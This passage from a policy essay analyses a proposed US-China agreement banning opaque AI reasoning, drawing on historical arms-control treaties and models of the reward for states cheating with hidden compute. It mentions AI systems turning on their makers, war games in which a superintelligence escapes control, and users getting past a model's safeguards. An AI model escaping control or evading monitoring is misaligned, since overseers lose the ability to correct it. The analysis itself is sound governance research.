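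Plan A has four principles. Governments would ban rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research. Developers would publish what happens in their frontier research centres, including the architectures and training methods. Companies in many countries could catch up with the frontier. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new data centres, because either the chips would have built-in switches or the data centres would be in a third country within the rival's reach.

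The publishing rule would reveal far more than a legibility inspection, because a rival would see how a model was made, not just the finished model. The plan keeps model weights and customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he calls "a serious concession to China", but not its lead in compute. Plan A would lock in some of that compute lead. On the estimates given earlier, the United States has five to nine times as much AI compute as China, so with identical algorithms it would have the same advantage in effective compute, though several American companies would share that compute.

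Kokotajlo gives three reasons for the United States to accept. The AI systems might turn on their makers. Countries that expect a rival's superintelligence to make them powerless might start a war to prevent it. And whoever controls superintelligence might become a dictator in America, so nearly everyone except the person likely to gain that control should prefer a deal.

The leader's condition stated above treats the state as a single actor that wins or loses, so it leaves out the fear of dictatorship. A senator, a general and the head of an AI company could each lose out under a dictatorship even if the United States won. That risk gives them a reason to support an agreement even if they aren't worried about war or rogue systems. The prospect of such power might also lead a president who expected to control the winning system to reject the same agreement.

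Kokotajlo said that the United States is probably the side less likely to end up wanting a deal. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do, but he also expects a country in the lead to conclude that things are fine and keep going. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors conceded that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the side in front, and added that an American wish for a deal would become more plausible if China caught up. The critique itself doubts that China, the laggard, would see the need for one.

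The critic also raises an objection that applies especially to the leader. If the American economy relied more on AI chips than the Chinese economy did, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centres, and an American politician who foresaw this would refuse to sign. An agreement limited to legibility avoids this problem, but it would still need a penalty for cheating, and the leader would want to know in advance which side the penalty would hurt more.

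### A full halt and the national-security objection

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further than Plan A. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, have inspectors monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum to train.

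They admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", might leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the agreement is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also say neither government was worried enough to agree as of mid-2025.

Suppose an agreement eliminated a 10% risk of disaster but cut the leader's chance of prevailing from 71% to 50%. The leader would gain only if its enmity, meaning how bad it considers losing to its rival relative to the disaster, were below about 0.42. If the disaster is extinction, most people would probably put it below that. But for an official who thinks the risk is only 1%, the same agreement would require an enmity below about 0.05, and few American officials are likely to consider a Chinese victory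 so minor by comparison. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore seems to matter more here than disagreement about China.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies comply, and because it is behind in foundation models and chips and so benefits if everyone else slows down. They want the United States to go as fast as possible while denying China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access.

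The two reasons depend on each other. A laggard that complied would slow down too, and the benefit that Dodge and Hochberg describe comes from "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up". If inspectors could reliably catch cheating, what would remain is the smaller advantage that an equal tax may give a laggard. But they also think that verification is almost impossible, because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon without any visible change in what a state possesses. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which they edited.)

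That objection is stronger against rules about how states use AI than against a rule about how they build it, because an inspector can check a declared model's design regardless of how the model has been used. The objection applies fully to undeclared models.

Dodge and Hochberg add that a state that breaks an arms control treaty can learn more about the restricted weapons than a state that obeys it. This is a serious problem for a legibility agreement, because a compliant leader would have no large opaque systems to study and might not recognise what a cheating rival's system could do. A narrow research exemption might help, but a cheater could also use it to conceal violations.

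### The American position in 2026

President Trump's public statements put him near the bottom of the table, where the danger is small and the leader refuses. In September he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". On the day of his summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

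Some of the people building the technology rate the danger higher. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that in the same week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

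The administration has agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. This fits the leader's condition quite well, because the promise does not reduce the American lead or let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and described the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. A legibility requirement would take away some of that lead and give Chinese inspectors some access, so the White House would have to believe in a much larger danger before it signed.

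Beliefs of that kind can change quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to Claude's deployment, because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. His group has run about 100 war games, in which the players quite often agreed on a global shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped control.

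### The Washington Naval Treaty

Leading states have accepted limits on their main weapons before. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of these ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each.

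Britain had the largest navy, but its lead was shrinking because the United States had begun a building programme that Britain, deep in debt after the First World War, could not afford to match. The Americans could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress was reluctant to pay. A fixed ratio spared both of them an expensive race and held Japan below them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage although it was asking for 70%.

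The Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage ratio overstated the United States' advantage over Japan in the western Pacific. The United States had two oceans to cover, and the treaty also stopped it from building new fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty would have allowed.

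The treaty still left the leaders with the industry their naval strength rested on, including American steelworks and shipyards. During the Second World War, the United States built far more warships than Japan could. A supporter of a legibility agreement could similarly argue that if the deal failed, the United States would still have several times China's compute.

However, a legibility requirement wouldn't fix the ratio between the two sides, as the naval treaty did. The treaty also didn't require anyone to explain how their ships worked, and it had no inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Japan's withdrawal gave its rivals two years' notice, whereas a state that left a legibility agreement might train a strong opaque system in months.

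### Multiple warheads and SALT I

Half a century later, the United States kept a lead that it might have traded away. In 1970 it began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to several different targets. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile.

The United States and the Soviet Union were already negotiating in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each offer suited the side that made it, since the Americans had finished their main tests and the Soviets still needed theirs. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years and set no limit on warheads.

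The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States. Its larger missiles could carry more. By the early 1980s it had 308 SS-18 missiles with up to ten warheads each, or about three warheads for every American missile silo. American officials now worried that a first strike could destroy most of those silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs on both sides.

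As the leader, the Americans gave a lot of weight to the advantage they would lose and too little to the benefit of binding a laggard that was about to catch up. A ban on opaque reasoning could raise the same problem. If American companies find an efficient opaque design, the United States will be tempted to protect it, but China may copy it within months. The better comparison is then between both states having opaque systems and neither having them.

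The Soviet Union might have refused a MIRV ban on any terms the United States could accept, so the outcome may not have been Washington's choice alone. Observers could also detect flight tests from a distance, which made a ban on testing easier to check than a ban on training opaque models would be. And MIRVs have no civilian use, so giving them up would not have delayed medicines or economic growth.

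Two other differences matter more for an American decision today. Kokotajlo notes that a country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to turn on it, while he thinks AI systems probably would under current conditions. Anyone who agrees with him should find a legibility agreement more attractive than a ban on MIRVs was. The second difference makes an agreement less attractive. The Soviet Union caught up so dangerously because it had bigger missiles to put the new warheads on. China is short of the chips to do the same with an opaque AI design, so the United States has less to fear from being copied than it did in 1972, and less reason to give up its lead.

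## Whether a lagging state would accept

Opponents and supporters of AI treaties both tend to assume that the lagging state would sign readily. Dodge and Hochberg assume this, as does the Plan A author who replied to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. A laggard probably would accept the tax itself readily, but it also has to consider the inspections, the leader's honesty and its own chances of catching up.

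### What the laggard would gain

In the earlier example, where the two states were equally strong outside AI, a leader seven months ahead had a 71% chance of prevailing, which left the laggard 29%. The table gives the laggard's chance in other situations, assuming a tax of 3 and effective compute that grows tenfold a year. The leads shown are before any tax.

| Who pays the tax | Laggard's chance, seven-month lead | Laggard's chance, three-month lead |
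|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 42% |
| Both | 37% | 46% |
| Only the laggard | 22% | 32% |
| Only the leader | 47% | 56% |

A common tax adds eight points to the laggard's chance when it is seven months behind. The formula for the leader's decision has a counterpart for the laggard, which can expect

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *eW*)

with the same symbols as before, so *W* is still the leader's chance of prevailing. If the danger without an agreement is 20% and enmity is 0.5, the laggard gains from a tax of 3 as long as the danger under the agreement is below 24%. It would sign even if the agreement made AI slightly more dangerous. On the same assumptions the leader needs the danger to fall below 16%, so any agreement that satisfied the leader would also satisfy the laggard, provided that signing had no other drawbacks.

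If power depends only on the ratio of effective compute, the tax doesn't improve the laggard's odds, so the laggard has to gain in some other way. It might learn the leader's methods from inspections. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of copying eventually cuts a six-month lead to three. That could be worth more to the laggard than the tax, since going from seven months behind to three adds 13 percentage points to its chance.

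A laggard that expects to lose also has reason to want the race to end. It is paying for chips and engineers and risking a disaster for a prize it will probably not win. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, the laggard did better when both sides were fully safe, even though it was certain to come second.

### Why it might refuse anyway

A legibility requirement might take away the laggard's best way of catching up. A state with few chips needs designs that make better use of them, and the most efficient designs may turn out to be opaque. Suppose Chinese engineers found an opaque design that needed a fifth of the compute, and kept it secret. With a lead ratio of 3.8, China would move ahead of the United States. Under the agreement, China could not use the design, and the United States would keep the full advantage of its chips.

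A laggard that expects to catch up unaided has less to gain from signing. If China is confident of cutting the lead from seven months to three, it expects a 42% chance without an agreement. It should refuse an agreement that would hold the lead at seven months, because its chance would fall to 37%, but accept one that would not slow its catching up, because its chance would rise to 46%. A Chinese negotiator would therefore look for anything in the package that would maintain the lead, such as continued export controls on chips.

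Inspectors may also be spies. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Satellite images gave Cottier and Bye only a rough idea of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but an inspector inside the building could count the chips. A list of inspected data centres would also give the leader a list of targets in a war and show it how weak the laggard was.

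An inspection would also expose the models themselves. Gao and colleagues used a legible circuit to predict which inputs would make a model miscount brackets, and a hostile inspector could use the same kind of knowledge to make a military system fail. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, favours technical talks with China but thinks neither side should explain in them how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data. A legibility inspection would reveal much more than those talks.

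The leader may already have opaque systems that it doesn't declare. The critique praises a Plan A recommendation to limit the gap between the models AI companies' staff can use and those available to everyone else. While that gap exists, China can't tell from American products what American laboratories have. If the leader secretly kept an opaque system while the laggard complied, the laggard's chance would fall to 22%, lower than with no agreement. Leaving safety aside, the laggard should refuse if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to do this undetected.

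### What China has said about limits

Chinese officials accept in principle that AI needs limits. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, the Foreign Ministry renewed its call in July 2025 for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". In May 2026 Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said in an interview that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" (CGTN 2026). But this position is compatible with fast AI development. Fortune (2025) described the government's approach in August 2025 as more calibrated, without slowing overall progress.

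In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing a joint slowdown, which was poorly received. He said it would require cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) explains that in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad.

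ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the CEO's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

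Some Chinese experts believe that both sides of the American debate over slowing AI want to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and took the comments from the Global Times, so they are better evidence of an official line than of what Chinese scholars think. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The article also reports that Beijing had released its own updated framework for AI risks.

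Other Chinese scholars are studying how an agreement might work. Several co-wrote the November paper by Shih and colleagues, which argues that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders.

On 8 December a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no (Zhang, 2026, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？外交部回应*). Mao said that governments should improve their safeguards against loss of control in good time, and that China supported work on AI safety through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies.

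Beijing seems keen to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit when Washington had issued no parallel statement. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian set out what the talks planned for November might cover. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and on which incidents a state must report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to report. These terms are more demanding than anything the two governments have announced.

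Chinese officials repeatedly call for equal access to AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should not be a "solo performance by any single country", PBS reported. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, Mao objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai. Xie told Newsweek that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and that Washington should not draw an "iron curtain" around AI (ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026)).

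In practice, equal access largely means access to chips. According to a Carnegie Endowment article, the United States sent technical experts to the first official talks in Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The article recommends rejecting any exchange of chips for safety commitments. McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing will negotiate seriously only under maximum pressure from export controls.

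None of these Chinese statements is about a rule for how states build their models, so they are only indirect evidence on legibility. A rule that binds both states might look less like containment than a slowdown designed in America would. But the extra resources that legibility requires are largely chips, so China would probably bring up export controls in these negotiations too.

### Whether China would think it needed a deal

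Plan A assumes that by 2029 the United States has a significant lead, which its advantage in compute will widen, and that China signs because it fears being left powerless. The critique counters that the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, might shrink. Even if the lead held, progress might be too slow for eight months to bring dominance, and even if progress were fast enough, Beijing might not foresee that outcome.

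The critic adds that China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and much else, and that a rising, confident power would need a lot of persuading to accept one of the most invasive deals in history.

The Plan A author who replied conceded that the argument is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. If China did catch up, the United States might want a deal more, but both states have to agree at the same time, and a change in the lead that makes one keener is likely to make the other less so. Fear of an AI disaster, by contrast, can make both keener at once.

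A legibility agreement would require less of China than Plan A, since neither side would have to give the other the ability to destroy its data centres. It would also give China less, because it wouldn't require American companies to publish their algorithms. The critic's doubts about whether China would feel threatened enough to sign therefore also apply to a legibility agreement, though less strongly.

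Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that the concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. For example, suppose *k* = 2 and the United States compensates China for the tax by letting it buy enough chips to double its effective compute. China's AI would be as capable as before the agreement, but American capability would fall. The lead ratio would drop from 3.8 to 1.9, shortening a seven-month lead to about 3.4 months.

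Friedman's dilemma is hardest to escape when the two sides care only about relative power. In the example with a 20% danger and an enmity of 0.5, both sides would gain from an agreement that imposed a tax of 3 and reduced the danger to 10%, even without a transfer of chips. If both governments estimated the danger at 1%, even eliminating it would not compensate the leader for its lost advantage.

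### Russia's proposal for an arms freeze

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, surprised the ambassadors in St Petersburg with Tsar Nicholas II's proposal for a conference to halt the growth of armaments. Best's *Peace conferences and the century of total war* gives two reasons why this suited Russia. The country was trying to modernise its industry and found arms spending more painful than Germany and Austria-Hungary did. It also hoped to avoid matching the new artillery with which Austria-Hungary was equipping its army. Best thinks the Tsar's motives were mixed, and that a new book by Ivan Bloch, who argued that modern weapons had made war pointless, may also have influenced him.

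Under Russia's programme for the 1899 Hague conference, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, states would not increase their forces or military budgets for a fixed term. They would also agree not to introduce new firearms of any kind or more powerful powders. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that Russia wanted to stop armaments from growing without reducing existing levels or upsetting the balance of power. The same limits would have applied to every state, as a common legibility tax would, but the ban on new guns would have stopped Austria-Hungary partway through its rearmament and saved Russia the expense of catching up.

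When Russia proposed limiting arms, other governments immediately asked what it stood to gain. Twenty-six states met at The Hague in May 1899 to discuss the proposal. The German delegates said their country was rich enough to pay for both arms and social welfare. On arms budgets, the conference produced only a resolution that limiting them was "extremely desirable". It did agree on rules for the conduct of war and on a permanent court of arbitration, which states could choose whether to use.

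Inspection got even less attention. When a Dutch delegate presented the Russian plan to ban new small arms, he said that presuming states might break their word would insult them. The senior German delegate agreed, and the discussion ended. Today's negotiators would not drop the subject so quickly, but Best observes that arms control proposals still repeatedly fail over on-site inspection.

A laggard that proposes a limit risks showing its rivals where it is weak. If China called for a ban on opaque reasoning just after an American laboratory had made a breakthrough in it, American officials would ask what their predecessors asked about Russia. States may find it easier to agree on a ban before any of them depends on what it forbids. The Hague conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because its military experts expected better aircraft. Best writes that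 states have since universally banned only weapons that the major powers thought they could do without. Keeping reasoning in text seems to sacrifice little performance at present, so now may be a better time to propose it than a few years from now.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States led in nuclear weapons in June 1946, when its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an international authority that would control nuclear production and inspect it everywhere. The controls would come in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. It had only about half a dozen bombs at the time, according to Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official.

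Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply, which reversed the order. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) describes a draft convention under which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. The Energy Department's history on OSTI explains that the United States was demobilising its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe, so it would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its nuclear industry to foreign inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. If the United States had then abandoned the plan halfway, it would have had the inspectors' findings as well as its bombs.

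The same problem would arise if the leader kept its opaque systems until inspections showed that the laggard was complying. With a seven-month lead and a tax of 3, the laggard's chance of prevailing would be 22% during that first stage, compared with 29% if it had never signed. If the leader converted its systems first, the laggard's chance would be 47%. The order would matter less if the first stage lasted weeks rather than years, but neither state could be certain that the second stage would come.

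Voting was another obstacle. The Baruch Plan called for decisions by majority vote, with no Soviet veto, and Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the United States held the majority. The Plan A critic expects China to object in the same way to any body in which democracies could outvote it.

Soviet documents suggest that the two sides later moved closer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1946 cable in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet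 Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

A fairer sequence might not have changed the result. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from designs its spies had stolen, so it could catch up without a treaty. China already builds strong AI systems, so it is less far behind than the Soviet Union was in 1946, and a legibility requirement would let it keep building them. China would have less reason to see the requirement as a way to preserve a monopoly, but it would also have less need of a treaty to stay competitive.

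The Washington conference of 1921 is a more hopeful comparison than the Baruch Plan for a leader that wants the laggard to sign. The United States made the opening offer in both cases, but Hughes began by naming American ships to scrap, while Baruch proposed giving up American bombs only as the last step.

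## How the reward for cheating grows with the tax

Even after both states had replaced their opaque systems with legible ones, either could gain by secretly switching back. Its gain would depend mainly on the size of the tax it escaped.

### Why the escaped tax is the cheater's advantage

A state that cheats keeps effective compute that its rival has given up, though it has no more than it would have had without an agreement. Suppose the leader has *R* units and the laggard has 1. If both comply, they have *R*/*k* and 1/*k*, and the leader is still *R* times as strong. If only the laggard cheats, it has 1 unit against the leader's *R*/*k*, so the leader's advantage shrinks to *R*/*k*. If only the leader cheats, it has *R* units against 1/*k*, so its advantage grows to *Rk*. In both cases, cheating changes the ratio by a factor of *k*. If both cheat, the ratio returns to *R*, and both lose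 the safety that the agreement was meant to provide.

Escaping the tax raises effective compute just as secretly inventing a better algorithm would. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. A state that escapes a tax of 3 therefore gains about a year of algorithmic progress on its rival.

The ratio form of the contest function turns this into a chance of prevailing. A cheating laggard has 1 unit out of a total of 1 + *R*/*k*, and a cheating leader has *R* units out of a total of *R* + 1/*k*. Multiplying top and bottom by *k* gives

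cheating laggard's chance = *k* / (*k* + *R*)

cheating leader's chance = *Rk* / (*Rk* + 1)

For a seven-month lead, *R* is 3.83 if effective compute grows tenfold a year and 7.3 if it grows thirtyfold. The percentages in the table are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Tax *k* | Cheating laggard, tenfold growth | Cheating leader, tenfold growth | Cheating laggard, thirtyfold growth | Cheating leader, thirtyfold growth |
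|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tax) | 21% | 79% | 12% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 85% | 17% | 92% |
| 3 | 44% | 92% | 29% | 96% |
| 10 | 72% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 100 | 96% | 99.7% | 93% | 99.9% |

For a very small tax, the two states gain about equally by cheating. As the tax grows, the laggard gains much more than the leader because it has more room to improve. At tenfold growth, the leader already has a 79% chance of winning, so it can gain at most the 21 percentage points that the laggard started with.

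The leader could lose more if the laggard cheats than it could gain by cheating itself. If it complies with a tax of 10 and the laggard cheats, its chance falls from 79% to 28%. Delaney and colleagues describe the same pressure on companies, where everyone might benefit from keeping models easy to monitor, but a developer may stop doing so for fear that others will outcompete it. A leader might cheat out of the same fear even if it didn't want to extend its lead.

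### The overtaking point

A cheating laggard draws level with a compliant leader at the overtaking point, *k* = *R*, where the tax delays the leader by exactly as many months as it was ahead. For a seven-month lead and tenfold growth, the overtaking point is a tax of 3.83.

The laggard's chance also rises most steeply at the overtaking point, if the tax is measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The slope on that scale is *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cheating laggard's chance, and it is largest when *c* is one half. A 10% increase in *k* adds about 2.4 percentage points to the laggard's chance near the overtaking point, 1.6 points when *k* is close to 1, and only 0.3 when *k* is close to 100. Misjudging the tax would therefore do the most damage if the tax was close to *R*. If negotiators expected a tax of 3 and it turned out to be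 5, a cheating laggard would have a 57% chance instead of 44%.

Faster growth raises the overtaking point. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithms improve three- to fourfold, the overtaking point is between 4.9 and 5.7. If the combined growth is thirtyfold, it is 7.3.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher range for algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year. With fivefold growth in compute, that would put the overtaking point between 13 and 28. But the estimate measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Some of that progress presumably comes from copying, so the estimate probably overstates the growth of the leader's own effective compute.

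The length of the lead matters at least as much. At tenfold growth, a cheating laggard overtakes the leader once the tax exceeds 2.2 if the lead is four months, or 6.8 if it is ten months. With a tax of 3, the laggard's chance of winning by cheating would be 58% with the four-month lead and 31% with the ten-month lead. The two governments could therefore agree on the size of the tax but, if they estimate the lead differently, still disagree about whether cheating would put China ahead.

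### When the leader gains more than the laggard

How strongly the contest favours the larger side affects the reward for cheating but not the overtaking point, which stays at *k* = *R*. If both quantities are squared, a laggard that escapes a tax of 3 raises its chance of winning from 6% to 38%. If their square roots are used instead, its chance rises only from 34% to 47%. Hirshleifer points out that in the standard Lanchester equations of combat, the larger force always wins. In a contest like that, a laggard would gain nothing by escaping a tax smaller than *R*, but escaping a larger one would take it from certain defeat to certain victory.

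Strength outside AI can reverse which state gains more from cheating. In the earlier example, each state had 1 unit of strength outside AI. With a tax of 3, cheating raises the laggard's chance from 37% to 47%, a gain of 10 points, and the leader's from 63% to 78%, a gain of 15. With a tax of 10, the gains are about 15 points for the laggard and 26 for the leader.

The leader gains more in this example because a common tax had reduced its chance, so it has more to recover. The difference form of the contest function gives the same order. The leader's gain is therefore limited to 21 points only if an equal tax leaves the balance of power unchanged. An American negotiator who argues that the tax would hurt the United States more than China should expect China to reply that the United States would also have more reason to cheat.

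### The chips and time a hidden system needs

The formulas assume that a cheater can use all its effective compute for opaque systems from the first day. A real cheater would have to keep most of its chips where inspectors expect to find them, and a system trained on the rest might not be worth having.

Suppose a state moves a share *h* of its compute to a hidden site. An opaque system trained there beats the best legible system the state could build openly with all its compute only if *hk* is greater than 1, where *k* is the tax. The state therefore has to hide more than a third of its compute when the tax is 3, more than a tenth when it is 10, and more than a hundredth when it is 100.

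Secrecy also takes time, because engineers have to equip the site and learn an unfamiliar design without outside help. Suppose a laggard hides half its compute and its secret programme runs three months behind its open one. At tenfold annual growth, three months of progress is a factor of 1.8, so escaping a tax of 10 gives a net advantage of 10 × 0.5 / 1.8, or 2.8. The laggard's chance is then 42%, not 72%. Escaping a tax of 3 gains it nothing, because the hidden system would be worse than the legible one. Under these assumptions, cheating gives the laggard an advantage only when the tax is above about 3.6.

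Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a hidden training run of 10^27 operations, about 250 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, would occupy roughly 20,000 H100 chips for two years, even if they ran nonstop. The site would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. At the mid-2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $625 million, which either government could afford.

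Two years is the longest run worth starting under Parshall's assumptions, because a developer that waited for better chips and algorithms could start later and still finish with a better model. The limit, in years, is

*T* = 1 / (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall uses slow rates that fit MIRI's draft agreement, which restricts research. A legibility agreement would let research continue. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, that term alone would bring the limit down to 11 months, and a cheater would need about 44,000 H100s to finish the same run in time.

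A large tax makes cheating easier to hide as well as more rewarding. If a legible system takes 10^27 operations and *k* = 10, an opaque system of equal capability takes 10^26. Completing those operations in two years requires about 2,000 H100s and 3 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones.

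A state that cheats may not have to buy the chips, because it could divert them from other users. According to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may be unaccounted for. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

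Even 100,000 H100s would be few compared with what a leader can use openly. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. With equal algorithms and training time, a hidden site of 100,000 could match a legible system trained at that data centre only if the tax were at least 15. For a site of 10,000, the tax would have to be at least 150. Taxes that high are plausible for sparse networks, but there is no evidence of them for reasoning in text.

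### Cheating only in the laboratory

A state could also benefit from an opaque system without deploying it. It could keep the system in a research lab, use it to invent better algorithms, and build those into legible systems that pass every inspection. It would still have to train the opaque system, but it wouldn't need the extra chips to serve millions of users or run an air force. Its rival would see only unusually fast progress, which could have an innocent explanation.

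This kind of partial cheating probably benefits the leader more than the laggard. In Gan's model, a tax of 4 halves the speed of a state's own research, so a hidden opaque system that did all the research would double the leader's speed. The laggard relies more on copying, so it would at first speed up by only about 10% if copying supplied 81% of its untaxed progress, or by about 42% if copying supplied 41%.

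Inspections may also give the other side some of the benefit of cheating. A cheater could keep its discoveries secret only by leaving them out of its declared systems, which would defeat much of the purpose of cheating.

A laggard could also cheat partially by slightly exceeding a limit. Redwood Research proposes that companies measure opaque serial depth, roughly how many steps a model can compute in a row without writing anything readable. If an agreement set a maximum, a laggard that allowed its models some extra depth might recover a factor of 1.5 out of a total tax of 10, which would raise its chance from 21% to 28%. Escaping the whole tax would raise it to 72%, but the laggard could commit the smaller violation inside a declared data centre and, if caught, call it a mistake.

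### Gains that compound

If AI systems do much of the research, a better system helps its owner build the next one. In Gan's model, research productivity grows tenfold while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. A small advantage early in that period can therefore become a large one by the end.

Suppose two equal states enter this period together and can't copy each other. One complies and incurs a tax of 4, while the other cheats. Under Gan's equations, the cheater leads by 5% of the capability scale after six months and 17% after a year. After 18 months it reaches the end of the scale and leads by 74%. The compliant state needs almost nine more months to get there.

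The formula *k* / (*k* + *R*) leaves out this feedback, so it may understate the reward for cheating at that stage. Copying would reduce the gap, but a state that hid its best systems would be harder to copy than one that published papers and sold access to its models.

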